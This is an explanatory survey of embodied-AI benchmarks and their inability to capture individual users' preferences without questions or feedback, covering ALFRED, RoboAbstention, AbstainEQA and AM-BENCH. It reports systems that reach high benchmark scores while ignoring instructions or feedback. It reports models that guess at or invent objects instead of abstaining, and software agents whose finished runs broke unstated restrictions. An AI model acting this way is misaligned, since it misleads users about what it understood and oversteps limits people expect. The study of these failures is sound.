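# Embodied benchmarks that allow no questions or feedback, and their effect on learning human preferences

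## What embodied benchmarks measure, and where the person is missing

Embodied artificial intelligence is the study of AI agents that have a body, either a physical robot or a simulated figure in a three-dimensional world. These agents perceive their surroundings, move through them and handle objects. A long-standing aim of the field is a household robot that does what people ask in ordinary language. Researchers measure progress towards that aim mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, usually set in a simulator, with a rule for scoring each attempt.

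In many of these benchmarks, the agent receives a sentence or a paragraph of instructions in English and no further help from a person. It cannot ask what the words meant, and nobody tells it when it goes wrong. *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) calls this "one-way communication", and a test that works this way is a one-way benchmark. Leaving people out keeps a test cheap and repeatable, but it also raises the question of what an agent can learn about the particular person it works for.

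An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting scene to success, failure or time-out. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, usually a trained model. The success rate is the share of episodes that end in the required state.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first benchmark to combine written directions with photographs of real buildings. Its dataset, Room-to-Room, contains 21,567 sets of directions that crowd workers wrote for 7,189 routes. Each episode places the agent in one of 90 buildings with directions averaging 29 words, and counts as a success if the agent stops less than three metres from the goal. People who followed the directions on a screen succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the best model and 13.2% for an agent that set off in a random direction. Neither the people nor the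 agents could ask questions. Anderson and colleagues note that people normally also use gestures and dialogue to reduce ambiguity, and that neither was available in the test.

### How ALFRED builds and scores a task

Room-to-Room agents only walk. In *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), agents also pick up, put down, open, close and slice objects, and switch them on and off. ALFRED is a good running example because researchers still use it as a standard test of household instruction following, though its design is now seven years old.

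The tasks come in seven types. *AgentSpec* (2026), a comparison of agent designs, lists one example of each from the dataset: place a bat on the bed, put two pillows on the sofa, put a heated apple in the fridge, cool bread and place it on the countertop, clean a mug and place it on the coffee machine, examine a pencil under a desk lamp, and place a box containing keys on a chair.

Shridhar and colleagues brought people in only after software had generated each task and its solution. A program first sampled a task type, one of 120 simulated rooms, a class of object and a class of destination, favouring whatever the collection had too little of. A planner with complete knowledge of the room then computed a sequence of actions, about 50 steps on average, to complete the task. Crowd workers watched a video of the planner's run and wrote a one-sentence goal and step-by-step instructions, as if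 for a "smart robot". At least three workers described each of the 8,055 demonstrations, which gave 25,743 descriptions in all. Other workers compared the three descriptions of each video, and the team replaced any that a majority picked as the odd one out.

Nobody involved ever wanted a potato heated. The instruction was written to describe something that had already happened, and random sampling presumably explains why a heated apple ends up in a fridge.

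Agents learn from the demonstrations by imitation learning. At each step, the model sees the instruction and the current camera image, and is trained to output the planner's action. It chooses among 13 actions and, if the action involves an object, marks the object's pixels in the image. The simulator handles grasping. A known weakness of this method is that flawless demonstrations don't show the agent how to recover from mistakes. Anderson and colleagues had reduced this problem in Room-to-Room by letting the model stray during training while a program supplied the shortest route to the goal from its current position. This raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 19.6% to 21.8%. Shridhar and colleagues explain that this is harder in ALFRED because the agent can make irreversible mistakes, such as slicing the only apple when the task calls for a whole one. Even where this correction works,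 it comes from a program that is given the goal in advance.

The simulator scores an episode by checking a list of goal conditions, which are statements about the final state of the objects. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions. A potato must be sliced, a slice must be hot, a slice must be on a counter top, and the same slice must be both hot and on the counter. An agent that puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four, so it earns half of the partial score, but the episode does not count as a success. Tasks have 2.55 conditions on average. An episode stops after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions.

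The first models succeeded on 4.0% of tasks in rooms familiar from training and 0.4% in new ones, while five people who worked through 100 of the tasks with keyboard and mouse succeeded on 91%. The scores are somewhat fragile because there are few new rooms, four for validation and eight for the final test. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that beat comparable systems in the four validation rooms with 13.8%, then dropped to 8.57% in the test rooms, well behind one of the systems it had beaten.

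### What a rising score measures

Scores have risen a lot since then. *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.79% in unseen test rooms with the step-by-step instructions and 56.04% with the goal sentence alone. Most of the gain came from something other than agents getting better at understanding what people ask.

ALFRED tasks of the same type need nearly the same sequence of subtasks, and a system can exploit this. Blukis, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution*, and Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, both obtained leading results without the step-by-step instructions. FILM exploits the similarity most plainly, using a template for each of the seven task types. A small language model identifies the type from the goal sentence, and other classifiers identify the object, the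 destination, whether to slice, and whether a movable container is involved. The "clean and place" template is to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and then off, pick the object up again, and put it at the destination. Min and colleagues wrote the templates by hand in less than 20 minutes. FILM scored 24.46% in unseen rooms with the goal sentence alone, and adding the step-by-step instructions raised this only to 26.49%.

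Qian and colleagues reused FILM's language module in their own system. The rise from 24.46% to 56.04% therefore reflects better mapping, object recognition and movement, while the system processes requests much as FILM did in 2021.

The words are still useful. The original ALFRED model solved almost no tasks when Shridhar and colleagues withheld the language, and an agent has to work out the right object from the sentence. In *An Analysis of Visually Grounded Instructions in Embodied AI Tasks*, Grazioso and Suglia (2023) trained an improved version of FILM's classifiers, which recognised the task type almost perfectly but got some part of the instruction wrong 11.7% of the time.

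A more extreme result comes from ALFWorld, which turns ALFRED's tasks into text games. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a fixed script that searches cupboards and counters in an order based on where the target object usually appeared in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it runs a template for the task type. The script solved all 134 unseen games. A trained language model with a 91.8% success rate still solved 74.6% when Chen and Chen blanked out every observation, because the list of permitted actions revealed where things were. When the game falsely reported that an action had failed, the model hardly ever changed its next move. ALFWorld has no vision and its objects lie in predictable places, so these results don't transfer directly to the 3D benchmark. But they show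 that an agent can achieve a high success rate while ignoring even the feedback it gets.

### Two senses of "interactive"

Shridhar and colleagues describe ALFRED as an interactive dataset. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) also classifies it as "interactive instruction following", in contrast to "passive" tasks that use fixed images. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) defines an interaction as an action that affects the agent's future state. ALFRED is interactive in this sense because the agent's actions have lasting effects, such as bread staying sliced.

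ALFRED does not test how an agent interacts with a person. Grazioso and Suglia note that its instruction-giver delivers everything "in one go", never converses, and assumes a follower who makes no mistakes. The field's ambitions are broader, since Deitke and colleagues include holding a conversation about one's surroundings in their definition of embodied AI.

Benchmarks differ in how much of a person they contain, and it helps to grade them:

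- The person gives an instruction and disappears, as in Room-to-Room and ALFRED.
- The agent reads a recorded dialogue between other parties and works out what to do from it, as in TEACh. It sees questions and answers but cannot put a question of its own.
- The agent can ask a clarification question, meaning one that it puts before acting to find out which goal the person has in mind, and get a live answer. In DialFRED the answers come from an oracle, a program that reads the simulator's true state.
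- The person reacts to what the agent does, during or after the action, and so gives corrective feedback.
- What the agent learned from the person in one episode is still there in the next.

These abilities can develop in any order. A system could remember a person's habits for months without ever asking a question, and many systems could ask a question but forget the answer by the next task.

### Three things the agent may not know

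How fully a benchmark needs to represent a person depends on what the agent doesn't know. Suppose a robot is in a kitchen with the cupboards shut, and a woman working at her desk tells it, "Fill the cup and bring it to me."

The robot does not know where the cup is, but the cup's location is a fact about the scene, so the robot can learn it by opening cupboards. Asking someone in the house would only save time.

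Now it opens a cupboard and finds two cups, one blue and one white. The instruction is underspecified because it fits more than one goal in this scene. Further searching will not help, because the right choice depends on which cup she had in mind when she made this request, and tomorrow she may mean the other one.

The robot also has to decide what to put in the cup. She drinks tea in the afternoon, never coffee, and didn't think to say so. This is a preference, something a particular person wants across many requests. The robot could learn it by asking, or by bringing coffee and getting a complaint, and it would be worth remembering. This case is not sharply separate from the previous one. If she always wants the blue cup, then "which cup?" was also a question about a preference, but a single answer would not have told the robot so.

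ALFRED tests the first of these heavily, the second a little and the third not at all. Grazioso and Suglia classified their system's errors on 821 instructions by hand. In 171 cases the target was out of sight, for instance inside a drawer, and in 106 the system misunderstood a description of where the object was. In 40 the worker who wrote the instruction used an unexpected name, such as "brown ball" for an egg. Only 24 instructions were underspecified, typically saying "soap" where a bar and a bottle would both fit. The classification has no category for preferences, and it is hard to see how ALFRED could have produced an error of that kind.

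The scoring rule probably explains part of the low count of underspecified requests. ALFRED's goal conditions accept any potato slice on any counter top. If a kitchen contains three mugs and the task is to wash "the mug", the agent can wash whichever is nearest. Qian and colleagues openly make use of this. Their system only has to recognise categories of object, not tell one potato from another, and it abandons its route to a distant potato when a closer one comes into view. Ambiguity can make the agent fail an episode only when a word could refer to two of the simulator's categories, as "soap" can.

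The same rule removes differences between people. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) represents an instruction-following task as a triple (*I*, *E*, *G*) of instruction, environment and goal test. In ALFRED, the goal test checks the final state of the objects. The triple does not include the speaker. To account for the woman at her desk, the test would need a subscript for the user, *G*<sub>u</sub>, so that the same words in the same kitchen could call for tea in her case and coffee in her neighbour's. In ALFRED, *G*<sub>u</sub> is the same for every *u*. A goal condition written for her request would either accept any drink or require a particular one, and in both cases her preference would not affect the score.

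One of ALFRED's demonstrations shows the effect. Three workers watched the same video of a cloth being washed in a bathroom sink. One described the goal as putting a clean rag on the top shelf of a rack, another described it as washing the pink towel and putting it back on the shelf, and the third wrote "Clean a red cloth." All three descriptions are paired with the same test, which requires the clean cloth to end up on the rack. An agent given only the third description would fail if it left the clean cloth beside the sink, even though it had done everything it was told to do.

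## The argument that an agent without questions or feedback cannot learn what a person wants

The robot that has found the woman's cup still has to decide what to pour into it. She wants tea, and in a one-way benchmark the robot has no means of finding that out. The argument that such an agent can never learn what a particular person wants runs as follows:

1. The instruction fits several goals in the scene.
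2. People differ in which of those goals they want.
3. Nothing the agent can observe before acting shows which goal this person wants.
4. The agent therefore has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong however well it sees and moves.
5. Without a signal from the person after it acts, the agent cannot find out that a guess was wrong, or that the person has changed. It will do no better on the hundredth request than on the first.

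The fourth step can be stated mathematically. Let *x* stand for everything the agent observes, and let *P*(*g* | *x*) be the share of people who would want goal *g* if they gave this instruction in this scene. An agent makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common goal, which gives an error rate of 1 − max<sub>*g*</sub> *P*(*g* | *x*). Better cameras and larger models can reduce an agent's error rate to this minimum, but reducing it further requires new information in *x*.

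The fifth step is a special case of a result about partial monitoring, which studies agents that make repeated choices with feedback that may not reveal how good those choices were. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sorts these problems by regret, the loss an agent builds up compared with always choosing the best action. Over *n* rounds, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, or grows roughly like √*n*, like *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, or in proportion to *n*. At the two middle rates, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent is learning. Regret grows in proportion to *n* in "hopeless" games, where the agent never learns because several actions might be the best one and the feedback is not enough to determine which. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the example of two actions with the same feedback,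 which is the situation of a robot that gets no response whatever it brings.

Regret is zero when one action is best in every case, because the agent then has nothing to learn. ALFRED is this kind of problem with respect to preferences, since its goal test is the same for every speaker.

### Fifty requests for a drink

In an invented example, 40% of people want coffee, 30% tea, 20% juice and 10% water, and a robot serves one person fifty times. The robot knows these shares but not which drink this person wants, so its best policy is to bring coffee every time. Even that policy makes 50 × 0.6 = 30 errors on average.

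The 40% of people who want coffee get the right drink all fifty times, and the other 60%, including the woman at her desk, get the wrong one all fifty times, so nobody experiences the average of thirty errors. On a benchmark that averaged over people, this robot would have a 40% success rate, the same as a robot that gave each person the right drink 40% of the time.

The robot could spread its mistakes more evenly by bringing each drink as often as people in general want it. It would then be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time and make 35 errors on average, but the water drinker would get water about five times.

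The robot makes far fewer errors when it can ask questions or get feedback. If it asks one question at the start, it makes no errors. If it never asks but hears "No, tea" after serving a wrong drink, it makes 0.6 errors on average, because 60% of people have to correct it once. Either a question or a correction is enough for the robot to learn the preference, as long as the preference doesn't change.

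### The formal version

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument to support PAHF, its method for agents that both ask questions and accept correction. In the paper's model, a person makes one request in each of *T* rounds. The person's preferences are hidden and may switch up to *K* times. The agent stores its beliefs about those preferences in memory, and each wrong action counts as one error. A round is ambiguous if even the best guess from everything the agent has learned so far would be wrong with at least some fixed probability ε<sub>0</sub>. The share of ambiguous rounds is γ.

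The first case is a person whose preferences stay fixed. An agent that never asks makes Ω(γ*T*) errors, so its expected errors grow at least in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds. The proof only adds up the error probabilities from the definition. There are γ*T* ambiguous rounds, each with an error probability of at least ε<sub>0</sub>, which gives at least ε<sub>0</sub>γ*T* expected errors. If the agent may ask *k* questions in each ambiguous round, each with *m* possible answers, the expected errors fall to O(γ*T*·*m*<sup>−*k*</sup>), meaning at most in proportion to that quantity. Each answer divides the probability of a wrong choice by at least *m*, so *k* answers divide it by at least *m*<sup>*k*</sup>.

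The bound supports a weaker claim than Liang and colleagues' conclusion that questions are necessary, because γ depends on what the agent has already learned. In the drinks example, a robot that never asks but hears corrections faces only one ambiguous request out of fifty, because after the first drink it has either been corrected or can tell from the silence that it guessed right. Its γ is therefore 1/50, and the bound allows it to make less than one error.

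Questions are much harder to replace when each request is ambiguous in a new way. If the woman wants the blue cup today and the white one tomorrow, correcting the robot today won't help it tomorrow, and γ stays high. So a robot needs questions to understand single requests. When a preference lasts, questions mainly prevent the robot's first mistake, which still matters a lot if that mistake can't be undone, such as slicing the only apple.

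The result about change assumes that γ is zero, meaning nothing looks ambiguous to the agent. If a preference may switch even once, an agent that ignores feedback after acting makes Ω(*T*) errors in expectation, while one that updates its memory at the first error after each switch makes O(*K*).

The proof of the first part relies on requests and scenes looking the same before and after the switch, so the agent's behaviour cannot depend on when the switch happens. Suppose there are two actions, the first correct before the switch and the second correct from then on, and the switch is equally likely to come at any round. At round *t*, the first action is wrong with probability *t*/*T* and the second with probability (*T* − *t*)/*T*. Even an agent that always picks the action less likely to be wrong makes about *T*/4 errors on average, or 12.5 in fifty rounds. To do that well, it has to know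 the new preference in advance and change over halfway through without any evidence of the switch. An agent that keeps serving the old drink makes 25.5 errors on average.

The theorem combines the two results. An agent that asks questions in ambiguous rounds and also learns from corrections makes O(*K* + γ*T*·*m*<sup>−*k*</sup>) errors. With about log<sub>*m*</sub> *T* questions in each ambiguous round, the bound becomes O(*K* + γ), which does not grow with the number of requests.

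The drinks example shows how the two kinds of contact compare. Suppose that after request 25 everyone switches to a different drink, while the overall shares stay the same. The averages per person over fifty requests are then:

| Robot | Questions | Corrections | Wrong drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Asks once, at the start | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Never asks, but hears corrections | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
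| Asks at the start and hears corrections | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks at every tenth request, starting with the first | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When a person's preferences change, a robot that has asked once does hardly better than one that never asked, because it is confident in the old answer and doesn't ask again. In Liang and colleagues' household simulation, an agent that could only ask questions did worse after such a change than an agent with no memory.

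### Asking again without being corrected

The last row of the table is evidence against the claim that only correction can reveal a change. The robot in that row receives no corrections, but it still detects the switch within five requests.

Liang and colleagues' proof assumes that an agent never asks when no round is ambiguous, which excludes such a robot. This assumption fits poorly with the rest of the proof, because an agent that knew the switch could come at any moment would be quite unsure of the right drink by the middle of the run, and those rounds would be ambiguous by the paper's definition. The result is sound for an agent that treats its memory as certain, but an agent that allows for change has a reason to check whether the preference is still the same.

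Researchers had already met this problem in data streams, where software classifies a constant flow of new cases. In *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014) point out that programs which request labels only for the cases they are least sure of can miss changes elsewhere, so their solution includes choosing some cases at random. In *Clustering Based Active Learning for Evolving Data Streams*, Ienco, Bifet and colleagues state that a program still cannot detect a change in the right answers without consulting an outside source. The fifth step therefore needs rewording, because the agent needs some fresh evidence about the person, but either a question or a correction can supply it.

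Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, provide some evidence from text models that an agent cannot replace feedback by checking its own work. They planted errors in good answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. They then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. For the larger of two revising models, another strong language model preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of these cases. These were errors of fact and logic, which a careful reader could in principle spot. Checking would help even less with a mistake about preferences, such as making coffee for someone who wanted tea, because nothing in the coffee shows that it was the wrong drink.

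### How far the assumptions hold

The bounds also assume truthful answers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken ones. If one answer in ten is wrong and the robot asks each person only once, it makes an average of five errors per person in fifty requests. As before, the errors are not spread evenly, since one person in ten gets the wrong drink every time.

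The assumption about balanced questions is stronger than it looks, because it requires a question with *m* possible answers to cut the probability of a wrong choice to 1/*m* of what it was, whatever the answer. With eight equally likely drinks, a guess is wrong with probability 7/8. A yes-or-no question would have to reduce this to 7/16, but one of its two answers must leave at least four drinks, and a guess is then still wrong with probability at least 3/4. No yes-or-no question meets the condition, so the factor *m*<sup>−*k*</sup> does not hold. This matters little in practice, since three well-chosen questions identify the drink, and in general the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

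Corrections also have to reveal the right action, but a real person may just say "no". The robot must then try the drinks one by one. Before any change in preference, it makes 1.0 errors on average instead of 0.6, and with one change it makes at most six errors in all. People may also let mistakes pass. If there are *n* options and the person objects to a wrong drink with probability *p*, the robot can make up to about (*n* − 1)/*p* errors on average for each new preference. That is worse than Liang and colleagues' bound of one error per switch, but it still doesn't grow with the number of requests.

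Most evidence on how informative real feedback is comes from chatbots. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier findings that only a minority of messages contain explicit corrections, and that short reactions mostly amount to accepting or rejecting an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from chat logs improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues are more optimistic. In real conversations, their larger model resolved 89% of the problems users had raised with access to the feedback and 70% without it. Their smaller model resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

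We can learn little about preferences from any of this, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately removed comments that would not apply to every user, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Their filter kept only 48% of the feedback. The discarded comments may be the most useful ones for a household robot.

The timing of a change also matters. The Ω(*T*) bound averages over all possible switch times, but if a person changes after request 48, a silent robot gets at most two drinks wrong. If someone wants something new every few requests, *K* is nearly as large as *T*, and a bound of O(*K*) guarantees little. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests a middle case with software agents that choose among tools, redrawing every user's preferences halfway through the run. The statistics that agents had gathered in the first half became worthless, but an agent that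 kept exploring alternatives adapted.

### Whether the scene already gives the answer

The best objection to the third step is that a home is full of evidence about the people who live in it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can infer what they want from the arrangement. In small test environments, their algorithm inferred which side effects to avoid and how to organise objects. Similarly, if the woman's cupboard held six boxes of tea and no coffee, a robot could probably infer that she would want tea.

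*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark that tests how well programs can learn real people's habits of arranging objects. Seventy-two online workers each arranged household objects six times, in a fridge, a pantry, a bathroom cabinet, a dresser or a display shelf. Ramachandruni and Chernova then removed some or all of the objects from one arrangement, and a program had to put them back where that worker had put them. Some programs used the objects still in place, some used the worker's other arrangements, and some used both.

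ConSOR, which used only the current scene, placed 37% of objects correctly in familiar environments and 31% in new kinds of environment. The best program, ContextSortLM, used both sources and reached 59%. Part of this gap comes from differences between the programs rather than the information they used, because ContextSortLM relies on GPT-4 and ConSOR does not use a language model. ContextSortLM used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might well do better. Requiring an exact match is also a harsh standard, because people sometimes put the same jar on different shelves.

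The scene therefore lowers the error floor without removing it. It is also better evidence for some preferences than for others, since a shelf can show where mugs belong but not which mug someone wants this afternoon. An agent can infer preferences from a scene only if someone has lived there. ALFRED's rooms have no resident, so the objection is more a reason to build benchmarks with traces of people in them than a defence of the existing ones.

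PARSEC also bears on the second step, that people differ in what they want, because people may have different preferences without minding if theirs aren't met exactly. When 108 raters ranked the arrangements produced by four programs, few of the differences were statistically significant, and Ramachandruni and Chernova infer that people tolerate reasonable variation. Such tolerance also lowers the minimum error rate for an agent without questions or feedback. If half the tea drinkers would happily take coffee, the silent robot's error rate drops from 60% to 45%.

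This tolerance has limits. For shelves laid out in a grid, 27% of raters said that none of the four programs matched the user's preferences, compared with 4% for environments with different types of surface. Raters also objected to irrelevant items in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. However, the raters were inferring a stranger's habits from earlier arrangements, and the user might be stricter or more relaxed.

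### Common sense, watching and old records

An agent might also resolve an ambiguous instruction by common sense, which could weaken the first step of the argument. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Its benchmark contains 290 preferences, such as storing perishable food in the fridge. The agent receives a vague new instruction and records of three earlier episodes of a simulated person's behaviour, and must name the preference that applies.

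When Xu and colleagues withheld the records, GPT-5.5 still named 82% of preferences about where things go and how to handle them, but only 19% of preferences about the order of tasks. With the records, the figures were 92% and 78%.

The 82% is impressive, but it depends on which preferences the designers wrote down. Common sense predicts conventional tastes well, and Liang and colleagues gave their simulated people unconventional ones so that it would fail. Neither set of preferences shows how predictable real people are, and an agent that guesses correctly for most people will still bring the rest the wrong drink every time.

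The improvement from the records weakens the argument more. This agent asked no questions and received no corrections, yet it learned something about a particular person by observing them. The conclusion therefore applies only to agents that also cannot observe the person's behaviour, as in ALFRED.

Observation has its own weaknesses. GPT-5.5, given exact written logs of every action, named 85% of preferences overall, while Gemini-3.1-Pro, working from video, named 58%. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that people act on false beliefs and biases, so a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences. A woman who drinks tea all week may not know that there is coffee in the cupboard. A question would clear this up even if another week of watching did not.

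Records of past conversations are another possible substitute for live contact. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests them with the MEMENTO benchmark. In the first stage, the instruction contains everything the agent needs, including personal details such as which cup is the user's favourite. The second stage repeats the task in the same scene but refers only to "my favourite cup", with a similar cup placed nearby as a decoy. GPT-4o succeeded in 95% of episodes in the first stage and 85% in the second, or 64% when a second-stage task required two memories. Llama-3.1-70b fell from 90% to 8% on the tasks with two memories. The agents often relied on common sense instead of the right memory, even though the test guaranteed that it was among the five they retrieved. Both models date from 2024, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

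MEMENTO shows that an agent can use a stored record to resolve an underspecified request. But the record contains the answer because the user gave it earlier, so the method still depends on contact with the person. A new user has no records, and old records don't include what has changed since.

### The case for keeping some tests one-way

A defender of one-way benchmarks can accept this argument and reply that the benchmarks were never meant to measure preferences. Finding a cup and carrying it without spilling is hard, and if the test also involved conversation, it would be difficult to tell which part the agent had failed.

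*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers good support for this view. This benchmark for simulated robot arms adds a preference to the instruction, such as picking up a mug by its handle, and scores whether the agent satisfies it separately from whether it completes the task. The agent can't ask questions and doesn't need to, because the preference is in the prompt. The paper tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movements. The strongest, π<sub>0.5</sub>, completed 97.5% of tasks with a preference about the path of movement and 100% of those with a preference about how to perform a skill, but it scored about 24 and 25 out of 100 for satisfying those preferences.

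This model would gain little from asking such questions, since it mostly fails to follow preferences it is already given in writing. Training on demonstrations raised the preference score across all preference types to 82 in familiar layouts, but the trained model scored only 28 in new ones. A one-way test can isolate this difficulty, which would be harder to see if the agent also had to discover the preference. The results also show the risk of reporting only whether the agent completed the task, because π<sub>0.5</sub> would then have had a perfect score on the skill tasks.

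## How current models handle instructions they should question

Permission to ask questions helps only if the agent uses it. The robot with the two cups has to notice that the instruction fits both, and then abstain instead of picking one. Abstaining means not carrying out an instruction, whether by asking about it, stating a doubt or declining. This is simpler to test than a whole conversation, because one reply is enough to tell whether the agent abstained.

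Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, test this with RoboAbstention, which contains 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given and 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. They test vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. In a robot, such a model plans what to do and other software moves the arm. The table gives an example from each of the eight categories, with the abstention rate averaged over six models. A "referent" is the thing an instruction refers to.

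| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink", with several drinks in view | 242 | 25.0% |
| Contradictory instructions | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
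| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no gesture | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks in view | 420 | 2.6% |

Yeke and colleagues generated the instructions in three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed the objects in each photograph, with their colour, size, state and location, and proposed everyday objects that were absent. They then used fixed rules to find problems in the list, such as two objects of the same class or an item too large for a container. Finally, a program filled in templates with the results. This makes it easy to trace why an instruction is in the test, but errors in the original list can lead to wrong labels. If Claude missed a mug, for example, a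 valid request for it could be labelled as a request for a missing object.

GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as a plan of action or an abstention. To check its accuracy, four people labelled 200 replies. All four agreed on 180 and settled the rest by discussion. The model's labels matched their final labels 97.5% of the time.

### Models mostly guess

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot actions, abstained on only 16.5%.

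The subjective requests come closest to testing preferences, and the models rank quite differently on them. Gemini Robotics ER abstained on 60.3% of them, far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (31.8%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (30.6%), GPT-5.4 (16.9%), Qwen (5.4%) and Llama (5.0%). But the same model abstained on just 2.6% of instructions like "Move that over there". So a model can be fairly good at abstaining when it doesn't know someone's favourite drink and still guess what "that" means. An overall abstention rate hides this difference, especially since subjective requests make up only 4% of the test.

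Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe and group the cases in which GPT-5.4 failed to abstain. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the model picked one plausible target and carried on as if the instruction had named it. In another 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as confirmed, and in 430 it made up an object that the photograph didn't support. A smaller group of 110 cases matters more for preferences. In these, the model treated a word like "favorite" or "ugliest" as a visible property, for example by choosing one mug as the ugliest.

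Larger models did not do noticeably better. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions abstained on 12.9%, 14.2% and 12.5% of instructions. Longer reasoning reduced GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 14.2% without reasoning to 9.8% at the highest setting. The drop was steepest for underspecified intent, from 17.7% to 5.1%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a workaround, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

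Some of these failures are not clearly mistakes. If a kitchen has two identical red bowls and someone asks for "the red bowl", most people would hand over one of them. The test counts that as a failure, so the 2.6% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. The subjective requests are fairer in this respect because the rules require the candidate objects to differ visibly.

Another 287 of GPT-5.4's failures were offers to search for an object and then pick it up. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) separates gaps in what the robot has observed from ambiguity in what the person means, and a robot can often fill the first kind of gap by looking. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a navigating agent to explore the room before it reports that the target is missing. RoboAbstention's judge counts "I would first scan the area to locate it" as abstaining,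 but it counts a plan to scan the desk and then pick up the note as acting.

### Abstaining when nothing is wrong

None of the instructions in RoboAbstention are clear, so an agent that refused all of them would score 100%. The results show how often models fail to abstain when they should, but not how often they would abstain needlessly.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, covers embodied question answering, in which an agent answers questions about a building from what it has seen there. They first asked 50 people to write 500 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and found that 32.4% lacked the information needed for an answer. The benchmark combines 1,636 unanswerable questions written by annotators with 1,636 answerable ones.

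The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.2% for people. On questions that depend on taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful, it abstained on 15.1%, compared with 75.2% for people. This category has less to do with personal preferences than it appears to, because someone who asks a robot such a question may just want an opinion. The people in the study gave one about a quarter of the time.

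By default, the models rarely abstained without a reason. In a separate run, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 44.1% of the unanswerable questions and, judging by its precision, on only about 4% of the clear ones. But when Wu and colleagues told models that a question might require abstention, the models abstained much more often on both unanswerable and clear questions. A short prompt raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 28.6% to 75.9% on unanswerable questions and from about 9% to 58% on clear ones, so its overall accuracy stayed at roughly 60%. With a longer prompt that listed the types of problem, an agent called HM-EQA abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions and nearly all of the clear ones.

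Further training taught the models that certain words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. A trained version of the small Qwen model caught 83.3% of these questions with few false alarms, but it caught exactly as many when Wu and colleagues gave it random images, and a version trained without any images caught 86.1%. Relying on wording does not work in a real home, where the same question may have an answer in one room and none in the next.

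### The same habit in software agents

The models in both robot tests are no longer the newest. Newer models have been tested on software tasks, which are not embodied. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. In these versions, the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools).

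Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 13.2% when it was ambiguous, and only 4.9% when restrictions were missing. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing restrictions, but every finished run broke the restrictions that Huang and colleagues had left out. It is harder to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists, so these violations do not simply show a failure to ask.

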